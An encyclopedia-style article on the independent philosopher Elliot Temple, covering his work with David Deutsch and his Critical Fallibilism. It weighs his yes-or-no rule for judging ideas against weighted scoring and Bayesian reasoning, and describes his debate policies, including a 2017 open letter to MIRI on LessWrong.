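# Elliot Temple: Career, Critical Fallibilism and Public Debates

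## Career and work with David Deutsch

Elliot Temple is an American philosopher who works outside universities and publishes almost entirely online, often under the name "curi". Temple learned philosophy through email discussion groups and years of conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, and later ran a discussion community called Fallible Ideas. In 2021 Temple launched a website and forum for Critical Fallibilism, a philosophy that revises the ideas of Karl Popper (1902–1994). Little biographical information is available, and most of it comes from Temple, in an interview, a newsletter and posts on a long-running blog.

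### The Popperian background

Popper, an Austrian-born British philosopher, spent much of his career on the problem of induction. Induction means inferring or supporting a general theory from repeated observations, such as concluding after seeing a thousand white swans that all swans are white, or at least that this is likely. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no rule of logic leads from the swans we have seen to the ones we have not. The past success of such inferences does not solve the problem, since relying on it is itself an induction. Popper went further than Hume and held that induction is impossible, so people must learn in some other way. In a passage that Sarah Fitz-Claridge quotes on the Taking Children Seriously website, Popper denied that we discover anything by inferring it from observation, and proposed "trial and the elimination of error" instead.

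Popper's critical rationalism holds that knowledge grows by guessing and criticising the guesses, never by proving or supporting them. Someone meets a problem, proposes a theory to solve it and then looks for what is wrong with the theory, by experiment where possible and otherwise by argument. This approach rests on an asymmetry between proof and refutation, since no number of white swans establishes that all swans are white, but a single black one contradicts it. A theory that survives criticism is still a guess, but one worth using. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that Popper had only one idea, from which the rest follows: everything begins with problems and "there's no royal road to solving them".

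Popper's followers are fallibilists, meaning they think any idea may be mistaken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) generally also look for an account of knowledge and justified belief that leaves room for fallibility. Popperians accept fallibility but reject justification. Deutsch draws an optimistic conclusion from fallibilism. In Nautilus' *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good to Be Wrong*, he observes that when Newton's physics turned out to be false, physicists did not go back to Kepler but arrived at general relativity, a more surprising theory than Newton's.

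The main rival to all this, in the circles where Temple has argued, is Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs should carry probabilities and that a fixed rule should update them as evidence arrives. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(E|H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. Suppose someone gives a theory a 30% chance, then sees a result that had an 80% chance of occurring if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The overall probability of the result is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.38, and the theory's probability rises to 0.24 / 0.38, about 63%. A Bayesian would say that the evidence has supported the theory, while Popper would say that the theory has passed a test and remains a guess. In *Against Bayesianism*,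 an interview with Deutsch, the podcast host Joe Walker describes the Bayesian doctrine as dominant in fields from decision theory to the philosophy of science. Deutsch and Temple both oppose it, and Temple later argued against it on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk where the Bayesian view is the common one.

### Taking Children Seriously

Deutsch works at the University of Oxford, and many physicists regard him as the father of quantum computing. His first book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), introduced Temple to philosophy. It treats Popper's theory of knowledge and quantum physics as two of the main strands of our understanding of the world. Temple (2016) writes in *Fallible Ideas Newsletter* that the book led to Deutsch's website, which led to Taking Children Seriously, a non-coercive philosophy of parenting and education that Deutsch and Fitz-Claridge had founded.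 Temple had no special interest in parenting but stayed because of the quality of the ideas.

Deutsch and Fitz-Claridge's view of parenting draws on Popper's theory of knowledge. Popper attacked what he called the bucket theory of the mind, which holds that knowledge flows into the learner from outside. If he was right, a teacher cannot put an idea into a child, and the child has to recreate it by guessing and dropping the guesses that fail. Taking Children Seriously credits Deutsch with seeing that this holds for moral and unspoken knowledge as well as for science, and for learning what others already know as well as for discovering something new. Deutsch and Fitz-Claridge concluded that coercion gets in the way of learning and that children have as much right to run their own lives as adults have.

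Few Popperians agreed with the founders. Fitz-Claridge recalls seeking out philosophers, friends and students of Popper more than thirty years ago and finding none who agreed. Some replied that children are children, which she took to be circular. Popper himself differed from the founders on at least one point, since late in life he called for strict licensing of television to protect the young. The critics had a point, because a theory of how people learn does not by itself settle who may decide for whom. The founders answered that question by applying Popper's political argument against unchecked authority to the family, which Popper himself did not do. Temple therefore first learned Popper's ideas from a small, unorthodox group of his followers.

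The group had begun in 1994 as an email list. In October 2016, Temple wrote of having been a philosopher for 15 years, which puts the start of Temple's work in philosophy at around 2001. Dozens of people were then active on the list, asking questions, working through family scenarios and arguing about anything that seemed related, including capitalism, marriage, animal rights, recycling, school and the concept of mental illness. The list also introduced Temple to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, which defends reason, individual rights and capitalism. Temple remarks that right-wing ideas were largely new to someone from the San Francisco Bay Area.

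### Years of discussion with Deutsch

By Temple's account, Deutsch liked Temple's questions and the two began to talk regularly. In the newsletter, Temple reports having "lost every major argument for the first five years or so", changed position on a great many subjects, and enjoyed it. Temple also reports "thousands of hours" of individual help. The estimate is Temple's alone, but it is not outlandish, since two thousand hours over the decade to 2011 would be about four hours a week. Temple writes that eventually no one in the community posted more, had more discussions or had read more philosophy books.

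Temple posted heavily from early on. In *How I Write a Lot*, a post on the curi.us blog, Temple describes reading the list silently for a month and then writing short replies, usually to a single claim by someone else. Seventeen of the first posts run from 54 to 309 words and average 143. Over the first ten years, Temple averaged more than ten posts a day, which, taken at face value, makes over 36,000. Deutsch often sent private comments on the posts.

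Temple defends this way of working with arithmetic. Two paragraphs can be arranged in two orders and three in six, but ten can be arranged in 3,628,800. Ten paragraphs also contain 45 pairs that have to fit together, while three contain only three. Temple concedes that these are poor models of real writing, but draws sensible advice from them, which is to write many short, self-contained pieces before trying long ones, and to start a new draft when one has gone badly wrong instead of repairing it. Temple began to study grammar only about fifteen years in, and now thinks that starting earlier would have helped.

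Deutsch's second book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, came out in 2011. Temple made a website for it and, in the newsletter's words, "helped edit" it. In the acknowledgements, Deutsch thanks several people, "especially Elliot Temple", for reading earlier drafts and suggesting corrections and improvements. A central idea of the book is that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that if a detail is changed, they no longer explain what they are supposed to. The tilt of the Earth's axis is such an explanation of the seasons. A myth about a grieving goddess is easy to vary, because a different goddess or a different reason for her grief would explain the seasons equally well. Temple recalls on the blog arguing to Deutsch, before publication, that "easy to vary" is equivalent to "arbitrary". If this recollection is accurate, Temple discussed the book's substance with Deutsch as well as its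 wording.

### Programming and other work

Philosophy did not pay for most of this, and Temple also worked as a programmer. *Elliot Temple* (Talim, 2006), an interview Satish Talim published that August on a blog run by Ruby programmers in Pune, India, is the best evidence about this work. Temple was then living in Berkeley, California, had programmed on and off since learning Scheme and C++ at 13, and had done contract work for two years, mostly for a firm called Cybergroup. Temple had started using Ruby only that May and had so far written some scripts, a nearly finished version of Tetris and part of a business application. Temple told Talim that none of these projects was big.

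The interview shows that Temple was working as a contract programmer, but it doesn't support any larger claim about Temple's career. Temple thought Lisp had the best philosophical underpinnings of any language but preferred Ruby, considering it better suited to the programs most people write. The only advice Temple volunteered to readers was to write unit tests, small automatic checks that reveal when a change has broken something. In reply to Talim's opening question about background and home, Temple also listed epistemology, parenting and politics as interests.

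Temple continued to work outside philosophy for years. Temple estimates that creating Critical Fallibilism took more than twenty years and over 10,000 hours, largely unpaid and alongside other jobs. That averages roughly ten hours a week, equivalent to a serious part-time second occupation.

### Fallible Ideas and curi.us

Temple's first substantial project under a separate name was Fallible Ideas, a website of essays on reason, tradition, parenting and related subjects. The title was meant to express humility and remind readers that mistakes are common even when people feel sure. In the newsletter, Temple asks readers not to take anyone's word for things, including Temple's, and recommends sharing ideas in public and reading the critical comments. The essays build on Deutsch's thinking and add what Temple describes as improvements from other philosophers and some new ideas.

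Temple also merged several discussion groups, including Taking Children Seriously, into one called Fallible Ideas because he thought they shared an underlying philosophy. The group's page, *Fallible Ideas*, lists the merged discussions as covering Deutsch's two books, Taking Children Seriously, and Autonomy Respecting Relationships, a body of ideas about adult relationships that Deutsch also helped to found. The archive holds nearly 5,000 conversations but is incomplete before August 2018. Members had to post in plain text and put their replies below the words they were answering. The page recommended using an anonymous email address.

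An exchange from May 2019 gives an idea of how the Fallible Ideas group worked. Four years earlier, Ron Garret had written on a personal blog that all reasoning has to start from assumptions (Garret, 2019, *Reasoning without assumptions*). Temple challenged this in the comments and offered to explain the objection if Garret raised the question on the group. Garret did so and invited Temple to respond. The reply came the next day and began by quoting the original post to answer it piece by piece. Temple has long preferred to hold arguments in places where the text remains available, and doesn't trust sites run by other people to keep their archives open and their links working.

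The blog, curi.us, served the same purpose. Temple added forum-like features to its comment section, which collected over 20,000 posts before discussion moved elsewhere. There was also a podcast, which Temple called "a show about learning" in *Fallible Ideas Podcast*. Its episodes cover topics such as schooling, social convention and how to criticise research papers.

Temple sold some of this work. The 2016 newsletter advertised a paid essay on mental illness, which Temple, following the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, regards as a harmful myth. *Yes or No Philosophy*, a set of videos and essays that took about a month to make, followed in 2017. Temple taught philosophy on paid calls in 2018 and 2019 and gave a course on Critical Fallibilism in 2020. Temple still describes the work on Critical Fallibilism as largely unpaid, so these sales cannot have covered much of it.

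### The move to Critical Fallibilism

Temple developed Critical Fallibilism for about a decade before its website and forum opened in 2021. In 2010 he challenged Popper's idea of critical preference, that criticism can leave us preferring one theory to another by degree. *Yes or No Philosophy* set out the replacement, which judges ideas only as refuted or non-refuted. The old email group is now marked inactive and directs visitors to the new address. On LessWrong, Temple says the philosophy builds most on Popper's critical rationalism.

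By Temple's count, the new forum has gathered around 15,000 posts since 2021, or roughly nine a day. That is slightly fewer from all members together than Temple alone once wrote. Part of the reason is surely the general decline of email lists and forums, which Temple laments and blames on the move to social media. The balance of the work has shifted from discussion towards essays. The *Critical Fallibilism* page on the publishing platform Ghost lists three new essays from April 2026, two on debate and decisive criticism and one on bias.

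In *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More*, Temple (2026) also writes as a "former student" and withdraws a number of views, many of them learned from Deutsch. Temple now criticises Taking Children Seriously, thinks less well of big companies and of anarcho-capitalism (the doctrine that markets should replace the state), and believes that sexism at work is common, not rare as Temple once thought. Temple still favours classical liberalism and, with qualifications, still likes Rand.

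The essay's explanation of how those mistakes lasted so long concerns the way Temple first learned philosophy. Temple used to treat silence as evidence. If a dozen thoughtful people on a forum, each with thousands of hours of work experience, heard that sexism is rare and nobody objected, Temple inferred that none of them had seen much of it. Temple now thinks that people often keep such evidence to themselves, even on forums devoted to criticism. Published debate has a similar gap, because a position's leading advocates may never have heard the best arguments for it. Temple had dismissed *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, based on its critics' summaries. No opponent had corrected this in debate, and Temple changed sides only after reading the book.

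Temple regards these as practical failures that leave Popper's principles intact. That is logically fair, since a theory can be open to criticism and still go uncorrected when nobody offers the criticism. But these failures weaken the inference that someone who has argued a great deal has found their errors. Few people have had more occasion to rely on that inference than Temple, who posted ten times a day for ten years.

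## Critical Fallibilism and its rule for judging ideas

Critical Fallibilism is Temple's attempt to define what an error is and when an argument has exposed one. People have ideas for a purpose, such as answering a question, getting lunch or building an aeroplane, so Temple judges an idea against a goal in a context. An error is a reason the idea fails at that goal. A decisive criticism explains such an error, and one is enough to refute the idea unless someone can answer it. Temple calls an idea with no known decisive criticism non-refuted, and he allows no scores between refuted and non-refuted.

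Temple's April 2026 essay *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* gives the fullest recent statement of this binary evaluation. In one example, going to McDonald's for a burger succeeds at the goal of getting lunch but fails at the goals of getting a gluten-free lunch and of learning to knit. Temple applies this even to truth. When the essay appeared on LessWrong, a reader asked whether "2+2=5" is true for the purpose of not obeying the laws of arithmetic. Temple said yes, because it correctly answers a request for an equation that breaks them. The reader objected that truth in the ordinary sense does not depend on a purpose. The two usages seldom differ in practice, since most statements are meant to describe something accurately.

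### Decisive and indecisive arguments

Temple describes the distinction between decisive and indecisive arguments as Critical Fallibilism's most important idea. An argument is decisive if nobody can accept it and reject its conclusion without contradiction. A single white raven is decisive against "all ravens are black", but a million black ravens are not decisive in its favour, as with Popper's swans. Temple concludes that, logically, "indecisive arguments don't do anything", and therefore rejects calling arguments strong or weak.

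Nearly all decisive arguments are criticisms. To prove that an aeroplane will fly safely, an engineer would have to rule out every possible fault, but one engine fault can be enough to show that it will crash. Temple thinks that fallible people can never guarantee they have ruled out every possible error, even in mathematics.

Everyday arguments rarely take this form, and Temple recommends converting them. "I'll go to McDonald's because it's close" is positive and indecisive. If the goal is to eat within five minutes' walk, the argument becomes "I won't go to Burger King because it's over five minutes away", which is negative and decisive. Temple conjectures that an argument is wrong if nobody can convert it, though he accepts that people can often skip the conversion when little is at stake.

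A critic on LessWrong replied that if all arguments are fallible, then none is decisive. Temple answered with the example of a buyer who needs four bedrooms and finds a house with three. The buyer may have miscounted, but if the count is right, the house doesn't meet the buyer's need. A large yard wouldn't settle whether the house is suitable, even if every fact about the yard were certain. This is a good answer because whether a conclusion follows from its premises is separate from whether those premises are certain.

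The same critic's harder objection was that contradiction is symmetric. If an observation contradicts a theory, we have to reject one of them, but logic does not tell us which. Sometimes the observation is wrong, as with the reports of canals on Mars and cold fusion. The critic inferred that we have to weigh the observation against the theory. Temple replied that weighing is only one way to choose, but he did not describe another. His philosophy does suggest one, since a criticism is itself an idea with a goal, and others can criticise it in turn. For example, a failed replication can refute the report of cold fusion. But in 2011, when physicists in Italy measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, most of their colleagues kept relativity for months before anyone found the loose cable responsible. They strongly suspected that the measurement was wrong, but had no decisive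 criticism of it. It is hard to describe this without saying that they trusted relativity more than the measurement.

### What Temple borrows

Temple adopts Popper's fallibilism, account of learning by guesses and criticism, and rejection of positive support. Temple also draws on the Theory of Constraints, Eli Goldratt's management theory, which holds that a system's output is limited by its tightest bottleneck, so speeding up any other machine in a factory doesn't increase output. Temple applies this to ideas, arguing that most of their qualities are already good enough and that improving them further is wasted effort. Temple says the binary rule came first and Goldratt's work helped develop it years later. Goldratt's book *It's Not Luck* describes deciding whether to buy a boat by listing the drawbacks and buying only if every one has a solution.

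Objectivism seems to have contributed more to the philosophy's advice on learning than to its logic. The *Critical Fallibilism (CF)* entry in CF Dictionary, an unofficial guide to Temple's terms, lists Rand as the third influence. Another unofficial dictionary describes her contribution as integrating ideas and automatizing them, which means practising them until they no longer take deliberate effort. Ghost lists a recent essay called *Automatized Knowledge Can Resist Bias*.

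Temple first sold the binary rule as a course, *Yes or No Philosophy*, built around a two-and-a-half-hour video. The Critical Fallibilism website has since added *Introduction to Critical Fallibilism* and *Multi-Factor Decision Making Math*, which contains his most detailed argument against scoring.

### The argument against weighted scores

People often choose between options by scoring each one on several factors, multiplying the scores by weights and adding up the results. In *Multi-Factor Decision Making Math*, Temple objects that we can add only quantities of the same kind. Metres convert to feet because both measure length, but no general rule converts grams into cuteness. The conversion rate can also change which option wins. Temple imagines three options that each earn money from three sources. If all the figures are in dollars, one option wins with $17. If two of the sources pay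 in yen, at 100 to the dollar, a different option wins with $9.03.

Weighted scoring avoids this problem by converting every factor into a common unit of goodness. Temple accepts that this can work in narrow settings, such as chess programs that value a rook at five pawns and a queen at 9.75, but thinks the conversion rates in ordinary life are more or less made up. Temple instead proposes turning each factor into a yes-or-no question, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and multiplying the results, so that a single no makes the product 0.

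As an illustration, suppose someone scores two flats out of ten for rent, commute and quiet, where a higher score is always better. Flat A gets 9, 9 and 1, and flat B gets 6, 6 and 6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, flat A wins:

A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4

B: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.0

Now suppose the goal requires a score of at least 5 for rent and commute and at least 3 for quiet. Flat A fails on quiet, which refutes it, and flat B passes:

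A: 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

B: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

A defender of scoring could give quiet more weight. If rent and commute keep their relative importance, B overtakes A once quiet has more than 0.375 of the total weight. With a weight of 0.4, A falls to 5.8 and loses, but an equally noisy flat that scored 10 for rent and commute would still get 6.4 and beat B. That is the wrong result for someone who cannot sleep in a noisy flat, however low the rent. Temple's method handles such cases well.

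### Whether thresholds bring weighing back

This raises the question of where the 3 came from. The LessWrong critic told Temple, "Decisiveness is disguised weighting, if it isn't infallibility". Temple replied that goals have built-in breakpoints, where a difference in quantity makes a difference in kind. A price of $100 is a decisive criticism for someone with $20 to spend, but not for someone with $200. In an earlier discussion, Temple gave the example of a student who needs 87 to pass a course and would fail with 86.

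Some goals have breakpoints like these, but many do not. If the tenant merely dislikes noise a little more with each step down the scale, a flat scoring 2.9 fails and one scoring 3.0 passes, although that step matters no more than any other. To set the line at 3, the tenant has to decide how much noise to accept for a lower rent, which means weighing one against the other. Another LessWrong reader argued that clarifying the goal contains "basically all of the complexity of making a decision", after which the criticism is trivial. The reader imagined someone who already feels that one restaurant is best and adjusts the goal until only that one passes. Temple asked where the feeling came from, and holds that people can only have reached it by guessing and criticising. Even if he is right, this explains how the judgement arose but doesn't show that it involves no trade-off.

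Temple makes the same demand of people who use weights. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Temple also posted the essay on scoring, one commenter described how health economists value different states of health. In a time trade-off, people who are indifferent between ten years in moderate pain and eight years in perfect health give moderate pain a weight of 0.8. Temple answered that this records judgements people already have and does not tell them how to reach them. That's true, but it also applies to the tenant's 3. The commenters' answer also addresses the point about units, because a weight only has to express how much of one factor a person would give up for another, not a physical relation between noise and money. Simple addition can still go wrong when the value of one factor depends on another, as with the ingredients of a muffin, but then the scorer can use a different formula.

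In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, Temple conceded that scoring systems are sometimes useful, provided one first decides, yes or no, whether to use a particular system for a particular problem. This concession makes the binary rule far more practical, but it also weakens the claim that weighing cannot work, since a non-refuted plan may now consist of weighing things.

### When several ideas pass, or none

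Suppose a flat C scores 9, 9 and 3, so that both B and C pass. Temple's first answer is that this often doesn't matter, because most goals have many solutions and it isn't worth our time to choose carefully among them. When it is worth the time, Temple recommends a more ambitious goal. But if the tenant now requires a quiet score of at least 5, B wins, and if the tenant requires a commute score of at least 8, C wins. The result depends on which requirement the tenant raises, and the binary rule doesn't determine which one to raise. Temple would say that the tenant should guess which goal to adopt and look for criticisms of the guess, but the tenant may well find no criticism of either goal.

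Temple also offers a simpler method, maximising a single factor among the options that pass, which he calls "mostly OK" but not ideal. The LessWrong critic preferred to apply decisive requirements first and then compare the remaining houses on extras such as a swimming pool. Temple rejected this because he thinks indecisive reasoning does not work at all, so its convenience is irrelevant. For ordinary choices the critic's method is hard to fault, because it keeps the protection against fatal flaws and still uses everything else the buyer knows.

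A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the binary method reliably leads to mediocrity, since it selects projects that have no red flags but nothing amazing about them. Temple replied that we should ask whether a method works at all before asking how well it works. Someone who wants an outstanding project can make that the goal, but they would need to know in advance how good such a project would be, and people looking for one often don't.

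If no idea passes, Temple suggests thinking of more ideas, doing more research, choosing an easier goal or giving up and doing something else. For example, a tenant who finds only noisy flats and has to move on Friday can look for somewhere to stay for a month. Temple has argued that there is always some non-refuted idea about how to proceed if one is willing to ask for less. This is sensible advice, and it explains how a person can act decisively while the original question is still open.

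### Acting under uncertainty

The best challenge to Temple on probability came from Damián Gil, a reader who replied to the launch announcement for *Yes or No Philosophy* (Temple, 2017), which Temple had sent to several email groups. Gil borrowed an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A policeman hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The man could be a burglar, or he could be the owner, who was walking home from a masquerade party when a passing lorry threw a stone through the window, and who is now rescuing his stock. Neither explanation is refuted, and the policeman has to act at once. Gil would guess that the man is about 99% likely to be a burglar, and would detain him.

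Temple first suggested looking up who owns the shop, but as Gil noted, that misses the point. The better answer distinguished the probability *of* an idea, which Temple rejects, from an idea *about* a probability, which is fine. "That cow weighs 500 lbs" contains a quantity, but we either accept or reject it. We can likewise accept that a die has an 83% chance of landing on 1 to 5. An anonymous member of the group applied this to the policeman, who can ask how many people found in such circumstances are burglars. If it is 90,000 in 100,000, he should detain the man, and if it is 5 in 100,000, he shouldn't. Gil replied that this is just a longer way of saying that the policeman believes in the man's guilt to a certain degree.

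As far as the policeman is concerned, Gil was right. The Bayesian can also explain where the policeman should draw the line, which Temple's rule leaves to the choice of goal. Let p be the probability that the man is a burglar, b the harm done by releasing a burglar and c the harm done by detaining an innocent man. Detaining him does less harm on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or in other words if:

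p > c / (b + c)

If releasing a burglar is four times as bad as briefly detaining an innocent man, the policeman should detain the man if the probability that he is a burglar is above 20%. Temple could accept this as a non-refuted idea about what to do, but the decision would still depend on the probabilities in the same way.

Bayesians also have a general argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a theory passes its next test, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it fails. Whatever happens, they spend $1.20 and get back $1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book. A commenter on *Multi-Factor Decision Making Math* asked whether a rival theory of knowledge would be open to a Dutch book, and Temple did not address the question in reply. Temple could accept that betting prices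 should be consistent, since they concern events, and still deny that "general relativity is true" has a probability. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani also denies that anyone is obliged to assign such numbers, or credences, because the laws that supposedly require them rest on assumptions we need not make.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about explanatory theories, where there is no population of similar cases to count. Temple has a real point here. In a 2020 group discussion, *What is the standard view about how to judge ideas?*, Temple observed that there are infinitely many inconclusive arguments on any subject, and that people who weigh arguments have no method for choosing which few to include. Bayesians can spread probability over infinitely many possibilities, because an endless series such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1, but they still have to decide which theories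 get the larger shares. The usual answer is to favor simpler theories, and the LessWrong critic suggested measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Temple replied that nobody can compute this in general and that it depends on the choice of machine. Both objections are correct, though neither prevents people from using rough approximations. The critic also supplied a few lines of code that predict the next letter of a text from the letters that usually followed in the past. Temple pointed out that nobody does science this way, but the code does learn from repetition, which is all the critic had claimed for induction.

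### Real-world tests

One critic in the 2017 LessWrong discussion doubted that argument could settle such questions. The critic quoted the statistician George Box's line that all models are wrong but some are useful, and concluded that truth is a matter of degree and that ideas should be judged by whether they work. Temple was selling advice on parenting and other subjects, and the critic asked whether it helped the clients and whether Temple had measured this.

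Temple declined to discuss private clients and argued that their results could not settle the matter anyway. The clients might be unusual, they might not have followed the advice, or Temple might have explained it badly. In Temple's view, Popper's demand for tests applies to science, while critical argument settles philosophical questions. Evidence can play a part, but only through an argument about what it shows.

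Temple is right that a client's failure would not refute a theory of knowledge. But the critic was asking about the advice, and on Temple's own principles we should judge advice by whether it achieves its goal. Whether a family gets on better after a consultation is a question of fact, and researchers design controlled trials to deal with the difficulties Temple listed. Temple also makes factual claims for the method. When asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the method was more likely to lead to quicker and better answers, Temple said yes but gave no measurements.

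### Whether the rule is new

Temple announced *Yes or No Philosophy* in 2017 with the words "I found and solved a mistake in Critical Rationalism". Part of the binary rule was already in Popper's asymmetry between proof and refutation, but Popper and Temple treat surviving theories differently. Popper gave them degrees of corroboration, which depend on how severe the tests were and how well the theory stood up to them. He insisted that a theory's degree of corroboration is not the probability that it is true. If one theory has passed ten hard tests and its rival has faced none, Popper would prefer the first. Temple would call both non-refuted, unless the goal includes having passed such tests, in which case the rival fails.

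Dennis Hackethal's website Veritula attributes a similar rule to Popper, but Temple says that Popper contradicted it. In the introduction to the course, which Rosenbaum (2019) transcribed for the Fallible Ideas group in *ET's YESNO Intro video (transcript)*, Temple promises to quote passages from both Popper and Deutsch containing the mistakes the course is meant to correct. Temple has the better case on corroboration, because Popper ranked surviving theories by degree, while the rule allows only two verdicts, refuted and non-refuted. Hackethal's attribution is more plausible for the narrower claim that a single unanswered criticism is enough to reject an idea. The rule also conflicts with Deutsch's view that good explanations are hard to vary, because how hard an explanation is to vary is a matter of degree.

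Temple mentions two decision-making methods from outside philosophy that closely resemble his rule. Satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means taking an option that is good enough. Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, means rejecting every option that fails a requirement. Simon and Tversky were writing about how people choose between options such as houses and jobs. Temple's more original step is to apply this kind of rule to every idea, including scientific theories, moral claims and the arguments for and against the rule itself.

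## Rules for debate and the dispute with LessWrong

Temple designed his rules for debate to prevent an idea from staying non-refuted simply because the person who holds it never hears the refutation. The rules start from a question in the *Paths Forward draft*: if you are wrong, and someone else knows why and would happily tell you, how will you find out? Temple doesn't blame anyone for missing what nobody has thought of, but he calls it an avoidable failure to stay wrong when someone is offering a correction.

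### Paths Forward

Thinkers first publish their positions, because critics cannot correct an unstated view. CF Dictionary's entry on *Paths Forward* explains that the aim is to let even an outsider with no status or credentials reach the thinker. When a criticism arrives, the thinker answers it or links to an existing answer, which may be someone else's if the thinker endorses it and takes responsibility for its mistakes. If no answer exists, the critic has found a gap, and the thinker can reuse the new answer when others raise the same point.

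Reusing answers keeps the work manageable. If an author receives 200 criticisms a year and 190 of them repeat ten familiar mistakes, ten essays can answer those 190, leaving ten new points to think about. *In Defense of Debate*, which Temple posted on LessWrong in 2026, argues that a claim that sounds dumb should be easy to answer, since either someone has already explained what is wrong with it or the explanation is short. If the explanation is long and nobody has written it down, the person making the claim isn't dumb for not knowing it.

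The same essay contains the best argument for the rules. A public intellectual who is wrong about something important, and who collaborates but won't debate, can stay wrong for a whole career. Critics may know the correction, but the thinker decides which critics to listen to, and the correct view will often look foolish to someone with a false belief. One of Temple's supporters gave the example of Hugh Everett. Physicists barely discussed his many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics for over a decade after 1957.

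Temple would also judge experts by the state of the debate instead of by their status. If two people each think the other is an idiot, their positions are symmetrical, and this doesn't show who is right. To break the symmetry, one of them has to say something the other cannot truthfully say back. A capitalist who says that capitalism brings true freedom has not broken it, because a socialist can say the same of socialism. But the capitalist can add that companies under capitalism set their own prices, which is not true of a centrally planned economy, and the two can then discuss whether that is good. Temple's *Discussion Trees* recommends drawing a diagram of who replied to what, so that unanswered points are easy to see.

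Temple thinks willingness to argue can also break the symmetry. If one side has published its arguments and the other won't write any down, neutral readers should side with the first for now. But people stay silent for many reasons, as Temple found when neither critics nor admirers of *Silent Spring* would debate him. In *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More*, he concludes that it would be a mistake to hold this against either side. He suggests looking for what published debate leaves out by following citations back through several layers to early work, but warns that even this will miss a lot.

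In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a dozen failed projects to improve debate and argues that real disagreements almost never correspond to arguments that can be mapped. He was not writing about Temple, whose tree diagrams are less ambitious than some. People can talk however they like and add a point to the tree only when they are ready to stand by its wording.

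### Debate policies

In *Afraid to adopt Paths Forward* (2018), an anonymous member of the Fallible Ideas group feared that having to answer every critic could trap them in stressful discussions and force them to follow people who simply argued better. Temple replied that anyone who would rather do something else can say why and open that reason to criticism. But the critic can then dispute the reason, which prolongs the discussion.

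Temple's later solution was to publish the conditions under which he will debate. *Debate Policy* guarantees a debate to anyone who has published at least 20 articles totalling 20,000 words, keeps to one name, and honestly believes they know the subject and have something important to say. Books, papers and most other published work count too. The debate takes place in writing, and the challenger promises to continue until the two agree or one of them sets out a chain of impasses. An impasse is a statement of what is blocking the discussion. If they try to remove the block and get stuck again, that is a second impasse. Temple can stop after three in a row and the challenger after five. Temple may refuse a topic that doesn't interest him, but then he gives up the right to make claims about it that contradict the challenger's position.

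Temple says the policy saves him time. He used to give people who argued badly a fifth or sixth chance, in case their next argument was a good one. Now he can stop replying even if he misjudges one person in a hundred, because that person can invoke the policy. He reports that the people he considered unserious have all declined formal rules. But a busy person with a good point might also decline, and Temple would not find out what he had missed.

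When Temple explained the policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that 20 articles is a very high bar. The 20,000 words would take forty days to write at 500 words a day. Temple answered that he had never turned anyone away for having written too little, and that the requirement only limits what he guarantees to strangers he may dislike. But the guarantee exists to protect those strangers, and a nurse who knows one important fact and has never published anything would still depend on Temple's first impression.

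His April 2026 essay "The Prerequisites of Debate" adds conditions for a debate to be worth having. CF Dictionary's summary, *Prerequisites of Debate*, lists three: at least one person must know how to run a productive debate, both must care enough to try to reach a conclusion, and each must be able to win if the other says nothing. To meet the last condition, debaters have to know how much evidence would settle the question and show that they have it, instead of listing points in their favour. Someone who thinks in probabilities can do this by claiming that something is at least 80% likely and justifying that figure.

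These conditions would prevent many bad debates, though the last one would also exclude critics who can tell something is wrong but cannot yet say what. Temple has called it a tragedy that skilled debaters dismiss such people, and says he has techniques for bringing their intuitions into a discussion.

### The open letter of 2017

Temple wants others to adopt these rules. In *A Plan for Making Progress*, posted on the Progress Forum, he proposes that all public intellectuals publish debate policies. His best-known attempt to hold an organisation to this standard came earlier, in November 2017, when he posted *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion* on LessWrong as curi (2017). In it, he challenged the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, to answer Popper's criticism of induction. The post received 162 comments and a score of −12.

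The highest-rated comment, from jimrandomh, told Temple that he was "trying to create a social obligation" to read ten thousand words and write a few thousand in reply. Temple asked how LessWrong's members would ever stop being wrong if he, Popper and Deutsch were right. The user ChristianKl replied that thousands of philosophers could ask the same question. A supporter of Temple's answered that good philosophers are very rare. But readers could only find out whether Temple was one by doing the reading, and ChristianKl preferred to spend the time on Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation has practical uses. Another user said that people who are wrong about religion might burn in hell, but that this doesn't oblige anyone to study every religion.

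Temple has since argued that it is worth talking to someone who is probably an idiot if there is a 10% chance that they are a genius. This is true if the genius's help is worth more than the time spent on ten conversations. A well-known institute faces worse odds. If one critic in a thousand has an important correction and each debate takes ten hours, the institute would spend 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, for each correction. Temple accepts that famous people need stricter conditions for entering debates. Because attention is limited, there is no general duty to debate critics, but it is still possible to publish a policy stating who will get a hearing.

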